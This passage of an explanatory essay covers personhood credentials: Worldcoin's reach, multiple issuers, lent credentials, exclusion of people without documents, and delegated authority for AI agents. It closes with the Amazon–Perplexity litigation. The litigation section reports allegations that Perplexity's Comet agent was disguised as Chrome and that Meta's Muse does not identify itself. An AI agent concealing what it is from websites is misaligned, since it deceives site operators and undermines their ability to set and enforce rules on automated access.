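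The best-known biometric system is Worldcoin, or World ID, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. In July 2024 it announced that it had reached 6 million sign-ups, far more than its rivals Proof of Humanity, which had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena, which had several thousand. But 6 million is less than 0.1% of the world's population, so a concert promoter who had required a World ID that summer would have turned away almost every fan.

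Worldcoin has published the Orb's designs, which lets outsiders look for flaws but doesn't prove that a particular device matches the designs. By 2024, regulators in several countries had investigated the project, and some had restricted its data collection, claiming that it broke local law. They later lifted some of the restrictions. The project has its own cryptocurrency, which complicates the relationship between the issuer and the people it enrols. Sam Altman co-founded the company that led Worldcoin's development and also runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked when they wrote their paper. The paper says it doesn't endorse any particular system.

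Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but weaker evidence that she has enrolled only once. Maria's colleagues could honestly vouch for her under one name and her choir under another.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that people who distrust iris scans can use a passport instead. But one person could then collect a credential from each issuer. Suppose 20,000 people enter a draw for 1,000 tickets, and the seller accepts three issuers. If half of the entrants have one credential and half have all three, there will be 40,000 entries. Someone with one credential has a 2.5 per cent chance of a ticket, while someone with three has about a 7 per cent chance of at least one. This is unfair, but much less unfair than a draw that a reseller can enter under 20,000 invented names. The seller could reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such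 as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

### Credentials that people sell or lend

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but someone else may be using it now. Suppose concert tickets are sold first come, first served, with a limit of four per person, and a reseller makes £25 on each. A borrowed credential is worth up to £100 to the reseller, and plenty of people who don't want to see the concert would probably lend theirs for £20.

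A draw makes borrowing credentials less attractive. If each entry has a 5 per cent chance of winning one ticket, a borrowed credential is worth only £1.25 on average. Few people would lend theirs for a share of that, although more might if an app lent out their credentials for every draw. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people pass the personhood check and then hand the account to a bot. Similarly, bots can already send CAPTCHAs to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each.

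Limiting each person to one credential per issuer should make credentials more expensive to buy, because sellers give up something they may need themselves. Short expiry dates also help, because buyers have to keep finding new credentials. But using a separate pseudonym for each service weakens the punishment for lending. If the ticket seller catches Maria and bans her pseudonym, no other service finds out, so the ban doesn't affect her if she never goes to concerts.

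Privacy also makes lost credentials harder to replace. If Maria loses her phone and the issuer never recorded which public key was hers, the issuer doesn't know which key to cancel. It could give her backup codes when she enrols, or make every credential expire after a month so that she can soon get another. A month's wait would matter more to a jobseeker, who could miss out on a job, than to a concertgoer.

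### People without credentials, and the power of issuers

The 850 million people without official documents include many refugees. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use online. Others may have the right documents but struggle with the technology. Adler and colleagues suggest keeping credentials optional for basic services, but an optional credential can become necessary in practice.

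Suppose an employer receives applications from 1,000 real people and 400 invented candidates. Of the real people, 900 have a credential, while none of the invented candidates do. Only 100 of the 500 applications without a credential come from real people. A busy recruiter might ignore all 500, even though the advertisement said the credential was optional.

Adler and colleagues see this kind of inference as useful for AI agents, because an unverified agent looks suspicious if trustworthy people can easily verify theirs. The inference is much less fair to a person who has no passport. Employers and public offices would need to let such people prove in another way that they are real, for instance by visiting a job centre or a library, and to treat that proof as equally good.

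Issuers could also abuse their position. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer could add keys for people who don't exist and use them itself. Ticket sellers would struggle to notice the fake keys, because the proofs are meant to hide which key someone is using. Independent audits and a choice of issuers would help, but the more issuers a seller accepts, the more entries one person may get.

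Even an honest issuer can't prevent every kind of tracking. Websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask users to upload their passports to "renew" their credentials. Wrongful bans also become harder to escape if a site allows only one account per credential. Today, someone wrongly banned as a bot can often open another account. Under that rule they can't, so they need a way to appeal to a person.

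### What one verified person can still do

A verified jobseeker can still send an agent to apply for every vacancy. Employers know that each application comes from a real person who enrolled once, but not whether that person suits the job or wants it. A credential can make a limit on applications per person enforceable, but does little to reduce congestion without one.

A personhood credential doesn't verify its holder's name. The North Koreans who apply for American IT jobs under false identities are real people, and some could obtain valid credentials, so an employer that wants to exclude them has to check legal identity. Applicants could combine a personhood credential with other digital proofs, such as a university's confirmation of a degree, which would make it harder to invent qualifications.

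Public offices also have to deal with very long requests, which a single person can send. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the services most exposed to surges, so that governments depend less on fees when demand rises. But they point out that limiting the number of requests is unlikely to help when each request gets more complex. Courts already deal with a few people who file large numbers of meritless claims under their own names, and agents could make such people more common.

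### How an agent can show whom it acts for

Maria may want an agent to enter the ticket draw for her. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the ticket seller be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. Maria would create a digital authorisation for the agent to present, much as people already authorise a calendar app to read their appointments.

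Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to personhood credentials. A seller could then learn that an agent acts for a verified person, and that ten agents act for the same one, without learning that person's name. In a negotiation, the seller could also tell when several very low offers come from one buyer, who may have sent them through different agents to make the item seem worth less than it is.

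Shahidi and colleagues mention that some people use an agent to hide who they are. A pseudonym lets them do so, but someone who wants to sue the agent's user for damage needs the user's legal name, or at least a way for a court to obtain it.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research survey, treats identifying whom an agent acts for and deciding what it may do as separate problems. Suppose Maria authorises her agent to send up to five job applications this month, and it passes some of the work to a second agent. Cryptography can ensure that the second agent never gets broader permission than the first. If Maria then accepts a job, she needs to be able to stop both agents. This is more complicated if the second agent also works for her partner, who is still applying for jobs. The survey describes a system called VERA that would let that agent continue on the partner's authority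 after Maria withdraws hers.

Agents working at the same time can also exceed a limit by accident. If four of the five allowed applications have gone out, two agents might each see that one is left and send an application. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that avoids this by reserving part of the allowance before issuing a single-use credential for each action. The first agent to ask would be allowed to send the last application, and the second would be refused.

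Companies have concentrated on agents that shop. Besides Google's signed mandates, *Provable Authority* describes a Visa protocol that lets merchants check an agent's identity and an OpenAI and Stripe protocol that standardises how agents pay. A job site could use similar methods to check an applicant agent's authority, but it would have to count applications instead of money.

A valid signature can show that a known agent sent a request, but an unsigned request could come from a person or an agent, so a charge on agents still depends on agents identifying themselves. Providers have a reason to identify their agents if they get something in return, such as a connection that doesn't break whenever the site changes its layout. If identification only makes agents easier to block, providers have a reason to hide them.

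### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon reportedly first asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site about a year earlier. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet. In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused the company of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and told it to identify its agents. Amazon sued a few days later.

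Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sends it, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Perplexity also accuses Amazon of wanting to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, since Perplexity offers AI shopping tools and Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

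In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that an agent may break computer-hacking laws by entering a customer's account against the website owner's wishes, even with the customer's permission.

On 4 August a federal appeals court lifted the ban. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that this conclusion depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, the servers send back instructions, and the user's own browser contacts Amazon. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's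 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling was about who accesses Amazon's computers under hacking law. It didn't give agents a general right to conceal what they are, or require shops to give them access. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to stop it from shopping there. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords.

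*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Because the appeals court's reasoning depended on how the software connects, an assistant that reached Amazon through its maker's own servers might not get the same protection.

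Amazon reasonably wants to know when software is operating a customer's account, since a badly built agent could expose the customer's data or order the wrong things. But if a site can turn away any agent that identifies itself, the honest agents are the easiest to exclude. Requiring agents to identify themselves would work better if sites also had to admit those that meet published security standards and act within their users' limits. A ticket seller could accept this fairly easily, because it makes little difference whether Maria or her agent enters the draw as long as she gets only one entry. A shop that earns money from advertising would give up more by admitting agents.
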